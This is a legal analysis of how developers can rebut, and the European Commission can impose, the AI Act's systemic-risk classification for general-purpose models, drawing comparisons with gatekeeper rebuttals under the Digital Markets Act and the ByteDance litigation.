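Article 51(2) presumes that a model above the compute threshold has high-impact capabilities. But under Article 52(2), the developer has to show that the model presents no systemic risk. It could argue either that the model isn't among the most advanced (a capability argument) or that the model is among the most advanced but still presents no systemic risk (a low-risk argument).

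Read literally, Article 52(2) covers only the low-risk argument. It lets a developer plead that a model with high-impact capabilities should be an exception "although it meets that requirement". On this reading, it doesn't cover a developer who argues that its model isn't capable enough to meet the requirement.

The Commission solves this problem with the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65), under which the risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. A model without those capabilities can't present a risk specific to them, so a developer that shows its model lacks them has also shown that it doesn't present systemic risk. Recital 112 fits this reading because it treats the threshold as directly raising a presumption of systemic risk.

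A developer who argues that its model is highly capable but low-risk faces a different problem, because Article 51(1) appears to put every model with high-impact capabilities in the systemic-risk class. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) argues against this reading and holds that a model must also present systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it. Article 52(2) supports this view, since its exception for models that meet the capability condition would be pointless if meeting that condition were enough to classify them. The European Commission also leaves the argument open in principle, saying that a developer may argue that its model presents no systemic risks "for other reasons" than a lack of capability.

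Some developers need neither argument because their model isn't general-purpose. In its guidelines, the Commission gives examples of models trained with 10^24 FLOP to transcribe speech, play chess or predict the weather. These models exceed the 10^23 FLOP that normally indicates a general-purpose model, but they fall outside the rules if they can do only a narrow set of tasks. The same should be true of a weather model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

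### The capability argument and the moving frontier

Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with "the most advanced models", but it doesn't make clear how many models belong to that group, or whether a model has to match them overall or in only one field. A model could be two years behind in most subjects but equal the best at breaking into computer networks. Its average score would help its developer rebut the presumption, even though its hacking ability is the kind of capability the Act is meant to cover. The Commission would therefore have good reason to assess each dangerous field separately.

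The European Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification, so the capability argument gets easier to make every year for models just above the compute threshold. In 2023, a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP would have used about as much compute as GPT-4, but by early 2025 the largest training runs used far more. The developer could therefore have made a much stronger case for the same model in 2025 than in 2023.

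The Commission also says it will consider how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. This resembles the sliding scale in American merger law, but it works less well here because a model at twice the threshold stays there while the leading models advance. How far the model is behind the leading models would be a better guide.

Rebuttal can therefore partly substitute for updating the threshold. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, that single measure would lift the presumption from every new model below it. Under rebuttal, each developer has to prepare a file and the Commission has to decide each case, while developers who don't seek rebuttal keep the duties. But rebuttal is more selective, because the Commission can consider more than training compute. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP might be close to the frontier if it learned a great deal from a stronger model's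 outputs, and the Commission could keep it in the class.

Hacker and colleagues object that comparing a model with the most advanced ones creates a "moving target problem", in which older models lose their systemic-risk status as better ones appear, even though their own risks and uses haven't changed. When progress stalls, it also becomes unclear which models are the most advanced. The Commission's focus on the time of notification reduces the problem for models already classified as posing systemic risk, which don't seem to lose that status automatically. The problem remains for new models, since two equally dangerous ones could be treated differently because one developer notified the Commission a year after the other.

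### The low-risk argument

Hacker and colleagues find three elements in the definition of systemic risk. The risk must be significant, specific to high-impact capabilities, and able to spread at scale through the products that companies build on the model. A risk that lacks any one of these isn't systemic, but a developer would have to show that every serious risk its model might pose lacks at least one. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for these developers names four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

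How hard it is to rebut the presumption depends largely on what "specific" means, and Hacker and colleagues consider three readings that would have very different effects.

| Reading of "specific to high-impact capabilities" | Effect on the low-risk argument |
|---|---|
| Only the most advanced models pose this category of risk | Easy to make, because older models pose most of the same categories |
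| The most advanced models pose a significantly higher level of this risk | Possible, if the model adds little to the risk from less advanced ones |
| The risk comes from capabilities that the most advanced models have, even if others have them too | Very hard to make, because ordinary text generation would count |

They conclude that the reading based on the level of risk best describes the current law, though they would prefer a broader definition. This reading matches the Act's general definition of risk, which combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. It also fits the preamble's statement that systemic risks increase with capabilities.

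On that reading, a developer could test whether its model helps a beginner plan a cyberattack noticeably more than an older model does. If it doesn't, the risk isn't systemic, even if it is high in absolute terms. But a developer making the low-risk argument has accepted that its model is among the most advanced, so it would have to explain why a model that is better at most things isn't noticeably better at any of the dangerous ones. That seems difficult unless the developer can rely on its safeguards.

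### Safeguards as a "characteristic"

The European Commission does not accept safeguards, whether in place or planned, as grounds for leaving the class, because the model still poses risks that its developer must keep assessing and reducing. It therefore rejects the suggestion by Hacker and colleagues that "near-perfect guardrails" might keep a very advanced model from presenting systemic risk. The developer can instead use the safeguards to meet its duty to reduce those risks.

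A developer has a fair legal case for counting safeguards such as filters. If risk depends partly on how likely a harm is, a filter that blocks nearly all dangerous requests reduces the risk. Article 52(2) refers to systemic risks, and a model that refuses to help with weapons differs meaningfully from one that complies. The Court of Justice could accept this argument, since the guidelines don't bind it.

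The practical case against counting safeguards is stronger. A company can switch off a filter on a model it runs on its own servers, and anyone who can download a model can train it further until it stops refusing requests. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* notes that the Act recognises that the possibility of removing safeguards influences systemic risk. A successful rebuttal would also end the duties to test the model and protect it from theft, and without those duties the safeguards might not keep working. If the company later weakened its filter, it would have to notify the Commission again, but the Commission would depend on the company to do so.

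Under the Commission's approach, restricting who can use a model also helps a developer comply with its duties but doesn't release it from them. Anthropic, for example, limited access to Claude Mythos, a model strong at finding flaws in software, to selected and vetted partners. Mondaq describes this as the kind of measure that the EU's guidance on reducing systemic risk suggests.

Some measures are harder to classify as either safeguards or limits on capability. If a developer removes virology papers from the training data, the model may never learn the subject, which looks more like a missing capability than a safeguard. The Commission lists data curation among the information it would like from developers who argue that their model lacks high-impact capabilities. A finer rule would distinguish measures by how much work it takes to restore the dangerous ability: almost none for a filter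 on the company's own servers, a little for trained refusals, and perhaps a lot for knowledge the model never had. The Commission's rule is cruder, but it is easier to apply and keeps models covered when their status is in doubt.

### An invented case

A company plans a text model with 200 billion parameters and 16.7 trillion training tokens. It estimates that training will take 6 × (200 × 10^9) × (16.7 × 10^12) ≈ 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the threshold. The current leading models have used about 10^27 FLOP, fifty times as much. The company notifies the Commission before training and makes the capability argument.

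The European Commission says that developers should file what they know about the model's capabilities, including actual or forecast benchmark results. The company has trained several smaller models in the same way and projects their scores upwards:

| Test | Forecast for the new model | Average of five leading models |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | 71–77% | 94% |
| Software engineering tasks | 38–50% | 86% |
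| Simulated network attacks | 5–15% | 60% |

It adds the other details that the Commission strongly advises developers to include. These cover the model's design and size, how the company selected its data and trained the model, which kinds of input and output it handles, which tools it is likely to use and how much text it can take in at once.

The Commission would probably ask:

- Did the company test the leading models under the same conditions, with the same tools and the same time to reason?
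- Do the forecasts include post-training? Reinforcement learning could raise the software score considerably.
- Did a stronger model write any of the training text? If so, the compute figure may understate what the model can do.
- Does the model come close to the leaders in any one dangerous field, whatever its average?

With good answers, the company has a strong case, because even the top of each forecast is far below the leaders' average. If the software forecast were instead 60–90%, nobody could tell before training whether the model would be well behind the leaders or match them. The company would probably lose, because it bears the burden of persuasion. It couldn't overcome this by promising that the model will refuse to write malicious code.

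Suppose instead that the Commission accepts the original file, and a year later further training raises the software score from 45% to 82%. The facts behind the decision have then changed substantially, so the company has to notify the Commission again.

### No rebuttal on the public record

As of early October 2026, no filed or decided rebuttal under Article 52(2) appears to be public. Some may exist unpublished, because developers send their notifications through EU SEND, a platform that keeps submissions confidential, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office has worked mainly through technical compliance dialogues with companies. A developer and the Office could discuss a model's classification privately in these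 dialogues.

The Commission gained formal enforcement powers over these developers only on 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The requests concerned safety and security, copyright, and summaries of training data, and the article mentions no dispute over whether a model belongs in the systemic-risk class.

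Article 52(6) requires the Commission to ensure that a list of models with systemic risk is published, subject to the protection of trade secrets. The list would name the models in that class, so it would reflect a successful rebuttal only by omitting the model.

Developers may also have little reason to file a rebuttal. Those with the most advanced models cannot argue that their models are less capable than the leading ones. A smaller company may have a good case for this, but it would have to state in writing that its new model is well behind its competitors', and it would probably not want customers or investors to read that.

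## How rebuttal has worked for digital gatekeepers

No developer's rebuttal under the AI Act is on public record, but technology companies have contested a very similar presumption since 2023. The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) puts extra duties on "gatekeepers", large companies whose platforms other businesses depend on to reach customers. For example, a gatekeeper may not combine a user's personal data across its services without consent, or stop businesses that sell through its platform from charging different prices elsewhere. The European Commission decides which companies are gatekeepers and which of their services the duties cover.

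### Three conditions and their numbers

A gatekeeper must meet all three conditions in Article 3(1), none of which is numerical. Article 3(2) attaches figures to each condition. If a company reaches those figures, the Commission presumes that it meets the condition.

| Condition | Figures that create the presumption |
|---|---|
| Significant impact on the EU's internal market | EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or a market value of at least €75 billion in the last one, with the same service offered in at least three member states |
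| A service that is an important gateway for businesses to reach end users | At least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in the last financial year |
| An entrenched and durable position, now or in the near future | The user figures reached in each of the last three financial years |

The Act covers ten kinds of service, including search engines, social networks, browsers, operating systems, cloud computing and online advertising. Lawmakers wanted a faster route than ordinary competition law. According to the EU General Court's *Judgment of the General Court* (2024), they thought competition law applied only after the harmful conduct and required long, case-by-case investigations of complex facts.

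The figures measure absolute size, which can be misleading. Forty-five million people are about a tenth of the EU's population, and the EU's Digital Services Act uses the same number as a threshold that companies cannot rebut. Nearly everyone online uses a search engine, so one with 45 million users may still be far behind the leader. The turnover and market-value figures apply to the whole company, so a very large company's minor products meet them as easily as its main one. False positives are therefore most likely among the minor services of the biggest companies.

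### The rebuttal procedure

A company that meets all the thresholds must notify the Commission within two months. Under Article 3(5), it can argue in the notification that a service still doesn't meet the conditions. The Commission has 45 working days to respond once it has complete information. It can reject arguments that do not "manifestly call into question" the presumptions and designate the company. If the arguments do, the Commission can open a market investigation, which it aims to finish in about five months. It can also accept arguments at once when they "clearly and comprehensively" show that the service doesn't meet the conditions. ByteDance, TikTok's owner, pointed out this practice to the EU General Court.

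If the company still hasn't shown by the end of an investigation that the service fails to meet the conditions, the Commission must designate the company as a gatekeeper. The company therefore carries the burden of persuasion throughout.

The AI Act uses much of the same language. Both laws require a company to give "sufficiently substantiated" arguments that its case is exceptional. They differ mostly in what the company may argue about and what happens while it waits for a decision.

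| | Digital Markets Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the argument | The circumstances in which the service operates | The specific characteristics of the model |
| "Manifestly" calling the presumption into question | In the law itself | In the Commission's guidelines only |
| Deadline | 45 working days to decide or open an investigation | None |
| Duties during the dispute | Not yet in force | In force once the model meets the condition |
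| Later review | On request at any time, and at least every three years | An express procedure only for models the Commission designated |

Whether the duties apply during the dispute probably matters most to a company deciding whether to object. A gatekeeper has six months to comply after the Commission lists a service in its designation decision. A company whose arguments are good enough to trigger an investigation gains several more months without the duties, even if it eventually loses, whereas an AI developer gains no time by objecting.

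Rebuttals by platform companies and AI developers differ less in subject matter than they seem to, because both can involve rivals. A platform company can point to its rivals because they are part of the circumstances in which its service operates. An AI developer has to argue about its own model, but the legal test compares that model with the most advanced ones, including those of rivals.

### Twelve contested services

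The Commission has ruled on rebuttals for many services since the first companies notified it in July 2023. The table lists, for each of twelve services, the main argument and the approximate time from notification to decision.

| Service | Main argument | Time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail and Outlook.com | Email is an open system, so businesses can reach these users from any provider | 2 months | Not designated, September 2023 |
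| Samsung's browser | Small next to the leading browsers | 2 months | Not designated, September 2023 |
| TikTok | A challenger with no ecosystem, whose users also use rival networks | 2 months | Designated, September 2023 |
| iMessage | Meant for private messages, with little business use | 7 months | Not designated, February 2024 |
| Bing, Edge and Microsoft Advertising | Small next to Google's equivalents | 7 months | Not designated, February 2024 |
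| Advertising services of X and TikTok | Small part of online advertising | 2 to 3 months | Not designated, May 2024 |
| Apple's advertising and maps services | Small scale and low use in the EU | 2 to 3 months | Not designated, February 2026 |

Eleven of the twelve services escaped designation, a surprisingly high share under a law that describes successful rebuttals as exceptional. But companies choose what to contest, and they mostly don't contest the strongest cases for designation. Google, for example, would have had little hope of showing that its search engine is unimportant. The table therefore doesn't show the odds of escaping designation for a typical service above the law's numerical thresholds.

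Most of the successful arguments were about relative size. The Act's preamble allows for such arguments by listing the importance of a service "considering the overall scale of activities" in its category as relevant evidence. Bing had enough European users to meet the threshold but handled only a small fraction of the searches that Google did. Considering relative size corrects the weakness of a threshold that counts a service's users without comparing them with other services' users.

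Gmail is one of the largest email services in the world, but any business can write to a Gmail address from its own mail system without Google's permission. By contrast, a business that wants to reach people on TikTok has to use TikTok. A company can therefore rebut the presumption with an argument about how its service works, even when the service is very large.

The Commission decided the clear cases in two to three months, whether it accepted or rejected the arguments. iMessage and the three Microsoft services needed market investigations, which brought the total to about seven months, still quick compared with litigation.

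Rebuttal became routine for the secondary products of large companies, but it rarely exempted a whole company. Successful rebuttals reduced the number of services the duties covered at Alphabet, Microsoft, Apple and ByteDance, but all four remained gatekeepers because of other services. Samsung avoided the status altogether.

### ByteDance v Commission

ByteDance notified the Commission on 3 July 2023. The Commission sent its preliminary views on 26 July, received ByteDance's reply a week later and designated the company a gatekeeper on 5 September without opening a market investigation. ByteDance sued, and the court granted its request for an expedited procedure (Court of Justice of the EU, *Digital Markets Act*, press release, 2024). The court ruled on 17 July 2024, about eight months after the case began.

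By then ByteDance accepted that TikTok was a social network and that it exceeded all the thresholds. TikTok had 125 million end users in the EU in 2022, almost three times the user threshold. The parties disputed what ByteDance had to prove and whether it had done so.

**The standard of proof.** ByteDance argued that the Commission should have to investigate whenever a company raises doubts or offers evidence that looks sufficient at first sight. The EU General Court rejected this because Article 3(5) uses the words "exceptionally" and "manifestly". It held that a company has to undermine the presumptions "with a high degree of plausibility", but that the Commission couldn't demand evidence that settled the matter "once and for all" at this stage.

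The court was more generous about the kind of evidence a company may use. Arguments don't have to be numerical, as long as they relate directly to the presumptions. The preamble's list of relevant evidence is also open-ended. For an entrenched position, the list includes only how many years the service has reached the thresholds, which is nearly the same fact that creates the presumption. The court reasoned that companies could never rebut the presumption if they could use nothing else. Companies still cannot use two kinds of economic argument that are common in American merger cases: disputes about how to define the market and claims that their conduct brings efficiencies.

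ByteDance's annual EU turnover had stayed below €7.5 billion, so it was presumed to have a significant impact on the EU market only because of its worldwide market value. It argued that most of this value came from China and that less than 5% of its global revenue came from Europe.

The court found that the Commission had made a legal error by dismissing the company's turnover as irrelevant. Turnover reflects how well a company already earns money from its European users, while market value reflects how well it could soon do so. Low turnover can therefore help to show that a high market value overstates a company's importance in Europe. But low turnover alone isn't enough to rebut the presumption. If it were, the presumption would only have an effect when a company reached both thresholds, and lawmakers had made them alternatives.

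ByteDance's other arguments on this point failed. It could spend money it made in China on expanding in Europe, and it had no evidence that cultural or regulatory barriers prevented this. Its European turnover and user numbers had grown fast. The court therefore concluded that the Commission's error couldn't have changed the result, and it left the designation in place.

**Importance as a gateway.** ByteDance argued that, unlike Meta and Alphabet, it had no ecosystem, meaning a set of linked services that makes it harder for users to leave and for competitors to enter. The court accepted that an ecosystem is relevant but held that a single service can be an important gateway without one. ByteDance had also mostly asserted that it had no ecosystem, without explaining how its European services, such as the video editor CapCut, related to one another, although it was best placed to do so. And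 TikTok had reached half the size of Facebook and Instagram within a few years, so any lack of an ecosystem hadn't stopped it from growing.

ByteDance's other main argument was that TikTok users multi-home, meaning they also use competing services, so businesses can reach them elsewhere, such as on Instagram. But ByteDance's data showed that on every network it listed, more than 65% of users were also on two others. If that were enough to rebut the presumption, hardly any social network could be a gatekeeper, even though lawmakers had expressly included social networks.

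The court didn't rule out multi-homing, the use of several competing services, as evidence, but it asked how much time people spend on each service and how important each is to particular groups, such as younger users. Someone with three accounts may spend nearly all their time on one. ByteDance's evidence to the Commission covered only whether people used several networks, not how much they used each one or how important it was to them. Better data on time spent might have strengthened its case, though the Commission had found that TikTok's users spent more time there than on other platforms.

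ByteDance also argued that TikTok's position was not entrenched because it was a challenger to Meta and Alphabet. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Bytedance’s action dismissed by the CJEU*, the court agreed that TikTok had been a challenger in 2018 but found that it had since consolidated its position. TikTok had kept growing even after Meta and Alphabet launched direct competitors, Reels and Shorts. The court also rejected ByteDance's complaints about its rights of defence and unequal treatment.

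ByteDance lost partly because the court could also use the numbers that created the presumption to counter its objections. The court cited TikTok's growth to 125 million users against ByteDance's arguments about Chinese revenue and the lack of an ecosystem. Gaps in the evidence also counted against ByteDance because it carried the burden of proof. But the court said that a company cannot be required to take "excessive or unrealistic steps" to rebut a presumption.

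### The appeal

ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice on 26 September 2024, according to Agence Europe's *TikTok goes to Court of Justice of EU to have decision designating*. It argued that the lower court had distorted the evidence and misapplied the gateway test to multi-homing and to business users' engagement, according to MLex's *ByteDance's appeal over TikTok’s gatekeeper status published by top EU court* (2024). The Court of Justice heard the appeal on 12 May 2026. Reuters' *TikTok challenges EU 'gatekeeper' status at Europe's top court* (2026) called the case the first gatekeeper challenge to reach that court.

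At the hearing, ByteDance's lawyers said the Commission was using the presumptions so aggressively that a law meant for entrenched companies was catching fast-growing challengers, Courthouse News reported. The Commission answered that the law was meant to apply before a platform became untouchable. The law's text partly supports the Commission, because the third condition also covers a position that a company will foreseeably have in the near future.

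On 15 October 2026, Advocate General Andrea Biondi, who advises the judges, recommended dismissing the appeal. Reuters' *Setback for TikTok as EU court adviser backs gatekeeper label* reported that judges follow such opinions in about four out of five cases and that a ruling was expected in the coming months. The opinion covers only the selected points of the appeal that the Court asked Biondi to address.

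*The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past* (Schrepel, 2026) is a critical analysis of Biondi's opinion. Biondi kept the "high degree of plausibility" standard and explained that arguments must be "genuinely compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses". He called the lower court's use of the word "exceptionally" unfortunate. Article 3(5) provides that the Commission "may" investigate when arguments meet the standard, but Biondi gave companies a new protection by reading this as an obligation. Under his reading, the Commission can't reject such arguments without investigating.

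Schrepel objects that the "high degree of plausibility" standard has no basis in earlier case law. He searched 1,061 judgments and found the phrase only in the ByteDance judgment. In ordinary cases about abuse of a dominant position, the authority carries the burden of proof, and a company may bring new evidence to court. Under the Digital Markets Act, as Biondi reads it, the company carries the burden and must put all its rebuttal evidence in the notification. Schrepel accepts that lawmakers designed the Act this way. The design speeds up decisions and shifts more of the risk of incomplete evidence to companies.

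The rule on late evidence could be harsher for AI developers. A platform company has three years of user data when it notifies the Commission, but an AI developer may have only forecasts. If judges read the AI Act's similar wording as strictly, the developer might have to rely on those forecasts even after test results become available.

Litigation has been far slower than the administrative procedure. More than three years passed between ByteDance's designation and Biondi's opinion, and ByteDance had to comply in the meantime because the EU General Court refused in February 2024 to suspend the decision. Reuters also reports that Meta is challenging the designation of its Messenger and Marketplace services.

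### Designation below the numbers

Article 3(8) deals with false negatives. The Commission must designate a company that meets the three conditions even if it misses some of the figures, but it has to investigate first and can't rely on the presumptions. It considers evidence such as:

- the size and position of the company
- network effects, which make a service more valuable as more people use it
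- advantages from data or scale
- the cost and difficulty of switching to a rival
- links between the company's different services.

The Commission must also take foreseeable developments into account. If a company below the thresholds persistently and significantly fails to cooperate with the investigation, the Commission can designate it on the facts available. This gives companies less reason to withhold information that only they have.

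The first service the Commission designated by this route was iPadOS, Apple's tablet operating system, in April 2024. iPadOS was close to but below the threshold of 45 million end users, and it far exceeded the threshold for business users. The Commission also found that users were locked in. The investigation took nearly eight months, whereas the Commission had designated TikTok in two.

Cloud computing is a harder test. The European Commission opened investigations into Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure on 18 November 2025, according to SCL's *European Commission says Amazon and Microsoft cloud services may fall within the* (2026). The Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026), published on 25 June, describes them as the EU's largest and second-largest cloud services and as important gateways, even though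 they miss the quantitative thresholds.

TechCentral.ie's *European Commission considers classifying AWS and Azure as gatekeepers under Digital Markets* (2026) reported that AWS and Azure both have a large, established user base and that customers appear to face lock-in and high switching costs. Counting end users probably suits cloud computing badly, because a cloud service can be very important without having many end users of its own. For example, a shop may depend on AWS to run its website, but its customers deal with the shop and may never have heard of AWS.

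Bloomberg's *Microsoft, Amazon cloud arms set to face deeper scrutiny under EU’s tech* reported that the Commission had planned its final decision for November 2026. On 30 November, CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper* reported that the Commission was set to designate both services within weeks but hadn't yet decided. By then the procedure had lasted more than a year.

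Amazon says that competition in the European cloud market is healthy, and Microsoft complains that regulators are ignoring Google Cloud's growing power. CNA gives worldwide market shares of 28% for AWS, 21% for Azure and 14% for Google Cloud. A power to designate companies below a threshold makes designation less predictable. The Commission may have good reasons to stop after Azure, but Article 3(8) contains no figure from which Google or anyone else could tell where it will stop.

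All three services belong to companies that were already gatekeepers for something else. The Commission knew these companies well, so it could hardly have overlooked their products. The record therefore shows that it can correct false negatives among familiar companies, although this takes a long investigation. How well it would find an obscure company that the figures had missed remains unclear.

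### How far the record applies to AI

The closest parallel to Bing or Edge is an AI model that exceeds the compute threshold but is far behind the most advanced models. The developer of such a model has some reason for optimism, because the Commission accepted evidence of relative position several times under the Digital Markets Act, even though that law also describes such cases as exceptional. TikTok's defeat suggests that a developer will fail if it relies on something true of nearly every model above the threshold, or if it makes general claims where it could have supplied data.

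User numbers measure market position fairly directly. A service is an important gateway partly because many people use it, so TikTok's 125 million users were evidence of what the Commission had to establish. Training compute is only an indirect sign of danger, because a model trained with three times the threshold compute may be inefficient, specialised or old. Compute far above the threshold should therefore count for less against a developer than high user numbers did against ByteDance.

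The evidence for a rebuttal is also harder to produce for AI. Outsiders can estimate how many people use Bing and Google, and the figures usually change gradually. To show that its model lags behind its rivals', a developer needs comparable tests of them all, and further training can change the results within weeks. The email argument also has no easy equivalent, because showing that a highly capable model poses little danger is much harder than showing that messages pass between email providers.

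Wrongly exempting an AI model is also likely to do more harm than wrongly exempting a digital service. If the Commission was wrong about Edge, competition suffers for a while, but ordinary competition law still applies and the Commission can look at the browser again. If it wrongly exempts a dangerous model whose developer has published the weights, nobody can recall the copies. The Commission would therefore have good reason to treat a close case more strictly under the AI Act, even where the two laws use the same wording.

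## Designating AI models below the compute line

Articles 51(1)(b) and 52(4) of the AI Act together allow the European Commission to designate models below the compute line. The first covers models with "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to high-impact capabilities, and the second requires the Commission to judge them by the criteria in Annex XIII.

The words "or an impact" seem to cover a model that is well behind the most capable ones but widely used by businesses. This reading fits poorly with Article 3(65), which ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities. The European Commission's Q&A on the Act describes systemic risks as coming from the most advanced models "or from other models that have an equivalent impact". A developer whose model is designated only because it is widely used could still ask the EU courts to apply the narrower definition in Article 3(65).

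### Two powers to designate

The last sentence of Article 52(1) contains a separate power for models that nobody has notified. The two powers differ in ways that matter to a developer, as the text published by the European Commission shows:

| | Article 52(4) | Article 52(1), last sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | Those with equivalent capabilities or impact | Those "presenting systemic risks" that nobody notified |
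| Criteria | Annex XIII | None named |
| How it starts | Own initiative or a qualified alert | The Commission becomes aware of the model |
| Reassessment | On request after six months | No express right |

A developer that crosses the compute line without notifying the Commission already owes the extra duties, but a Commission decision settles any dispute about whether it does. The last sentence of Article 52(1) is not limited to models above the line, so the Commission could in theory use it to designate a model below the line without applying the Annex XIII criteria. A court would probably resist that, because it would let the Commission easily bypass both the criteria and the right to reassessment.

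Below the line, the burden of persuasion also falls on the Commission rather than the provider. On a natural reading, the Commission must show that the model is equivalent to one with high-impact capabilities. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the duties apply to a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP but not to one trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

### The criteria in Annex XIII

Annex XIII lists seven criteria, most of which the law-firm article *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union’s Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) summarises:

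1. **The number of parameters.** The Annex doesn't specify whether this means all of them or only those that process each token. For Qwen3-235B-A22B, the choice is between 235 billion and 22 billion.
2. **The quality or size of the data set.** Size is easy to count in tokens. Quality is harder to measure but may explain why a small model performs well.
3. **The compute used for training.** The Commission can also use the estimated cost, duration or energy consumption of training, which helps if the developer has disclosed little.
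4. **The kinds of input and output.** These include unusual ones such as biological sequences, so the Commission can compare a model for biology with the best of its kind instead of with chatbots.
5. **Benchmarks and evaluations.** These cover how many tasks the model can do without more training, how easily it learns new ones, how autonomously it works and which tools it can use.
6. **Reach in the EU's internal market.** The Annex presumes a high impact once the developer has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU.
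7. **The number of registered end users.** The Annex attaches no figure to this one.

The first three criteria overlap heavily, because a model with low compute will usually also look small on at least one of the other two. Counting how many criteria a model meets would therefore make it harder to designate efficient models, which are the ones the compute line is most likely to miss.

The presumption about business users is a small hybrid trigger inside the larger one. It settles only whether the model has a high impact because of its reach, and the Commission must still weigh that with the other factors. The Digital Markets Act also uses 10,000 business users, but only together with 45 million end users and a test of the company's size. On its own, 10,000 is a low number for a model sold over the internet. The presumption may also miss models with freely downloadable weights, because a company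 can run such a model on its own servers without registering with the developer.

### Applying the criteria to an invented model

Suppose a company trains a language model with 40 billion parameters on 16.7 trillion tokens:

6 × (40 × 10^9) × (16.7 × 10^12) ≈ 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP

That is 40% of the threshold. The company used a larger model to write some of the training data and then put a lot of work into post-training.

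| Criterion | The model | Points towards designation? |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 40 billion | No |
| Data | 16.7 trillion tokens, carefully selected | Size no, quality perhaps |
| Compute | 4 × 10^24 FLOP | No |
| Inputs and outputs | Text and computer code | Neutral |
| Evaluations | 91% on graduate science questions, 83% on software tasks and 58% on simulated network attacks, against 94%, 86% and 60% for the leading models; runs code and browses the web unaided | Yes |
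| Reach | 20,000 registered business users in the EU | Yes, by presumption |
| End users | 300,000 registered | Unclear, since there is no figure to compare |

The Commission would have a good case for designating the model. The legal test is whether the model's capabilities are equivalent to high-impact ones, and the evaluations measure this far more directly than parameter count does. The model scores within three points of the leaders on every test, including the one for a dangerous skill. With twenty thousand business users, any harm could also spread quickly.

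If the same model had only 500 business users, the case would be weaker but probably still sufficient, because Article 51(1)(b) requires either equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. If it instead kept its 20,000 business users but scored 75%, 45% and 10%, the Commission would have to rely on impact. The presumption would be a starting point, but the Commission would still have to explain how a model so far behind the leaders could have an impact like theirs, and popularity alone doesn't explain that.

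In the original example, the model may already have high-impact capabilities. If it does, the duties apply without a designation. But the company could reasonably say it didn't know, because it is unclear whether a model three points behind the leaders counts as matching them. A designation decision would settle whether the duties apply.

### From a qualified alert to a decision

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the Act's scientific panel can issue a qualified alert under Article 90 if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or that a model meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. Only the second ground leads naturally to designation, since a model can pose a concrete risk even if it is far from the frontier.

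A case would go through these steps:

1. If the panel needs more facts, one of its members, acting as rapporteur, can ask the Commission to request documents from the developer. At least a third of the panel must authorise this, which means 20 of its 60 members, and the AI Office can refuse.
2. The panel adopts the alert by simple majority, or 31 votes if all 60 members take part. The alert must name a contact at the developer, set out the relevant facts and give reasons.
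3. The Commission can then request information, evaluate the model or ask the developer to take measures.
4. The Commission decides whether to designate the model under Article 52.

The panel can't designate a model itself. Under Article 52(4), the Commission "may" do so after an alert, but it doesn't have to. A reasoned alert from independent experts would still be awkward to ignore, so alerts give some protection against a Commission that prefers not to act. That protection is weaker when the evidence is private, because the panel then depends on the AI Office to obtain it.

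The Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, a month before the call for panel candidates closed. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026, as it announced in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), so nobody could issue a qualified alert during the rules' first ten months. Members serve renewable two-year terms in a personal capacity and declare their interests. Most work in universities, according to the European Commission, and at most three come from any one country. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh is the chair and Nicolas Moës the vice-chair.

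Several panel members have written about how to classify models. Marius Hobbhahn co-wrote the proposal to identify high-impact capabilities from benchmark scores, and Lorenzo Pacchiardi led the study on when a modified model counts as a new one. The panel therefore has the expertise to judge when a model below the compute line matches the leading models, even though Annex XIII doesn't define what counts as a match.

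The AI Act's scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which developers lost control of models. It then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. At its second regular meeting, on 23 November, members discussed the scope of their first work on evaluations, cyberattacks, manipulation, weapons and loss of control. The Commission's account mentions no qualified alert.

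### Protections for the developer

Article 52 doesn't expressly give a developer a hearing or a statement of reasons before designation. But Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires EU institutions to hear a person before taking an individual measure against them, to let them see their file and to give reasons for decisions. Article 94 of the AI Act also gives model developers the procedural rights in the EU's market surveillance rules, which include at least ten working days to respond except in urgent cases. However, Article 94 is among the Act's enforcement provisions, so it is debatable whether it covers designation.

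*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which the European Commission adopted on 20 July 2026, sets detailed rules for model evaluations and for proceedings that may end in a fine. Its first article limits it to those two subjects, so it leaves designation without a detailed procedure.

| | Proceedings for a fine | Designation |
|---|---|---|
| Time to answer the Commission's preliminary findings | At least 21 days | No period set for designation |
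| Access to the file | The developer sees redacted documents, and its outside lawyers and experts normally see full ones | The general right, without detailed rules |
| End of the case | The Commission closes it by decision if it has no grounds for a fine | No rule |
| Time limits | Limitation periods for imposing and collecting fines | None |

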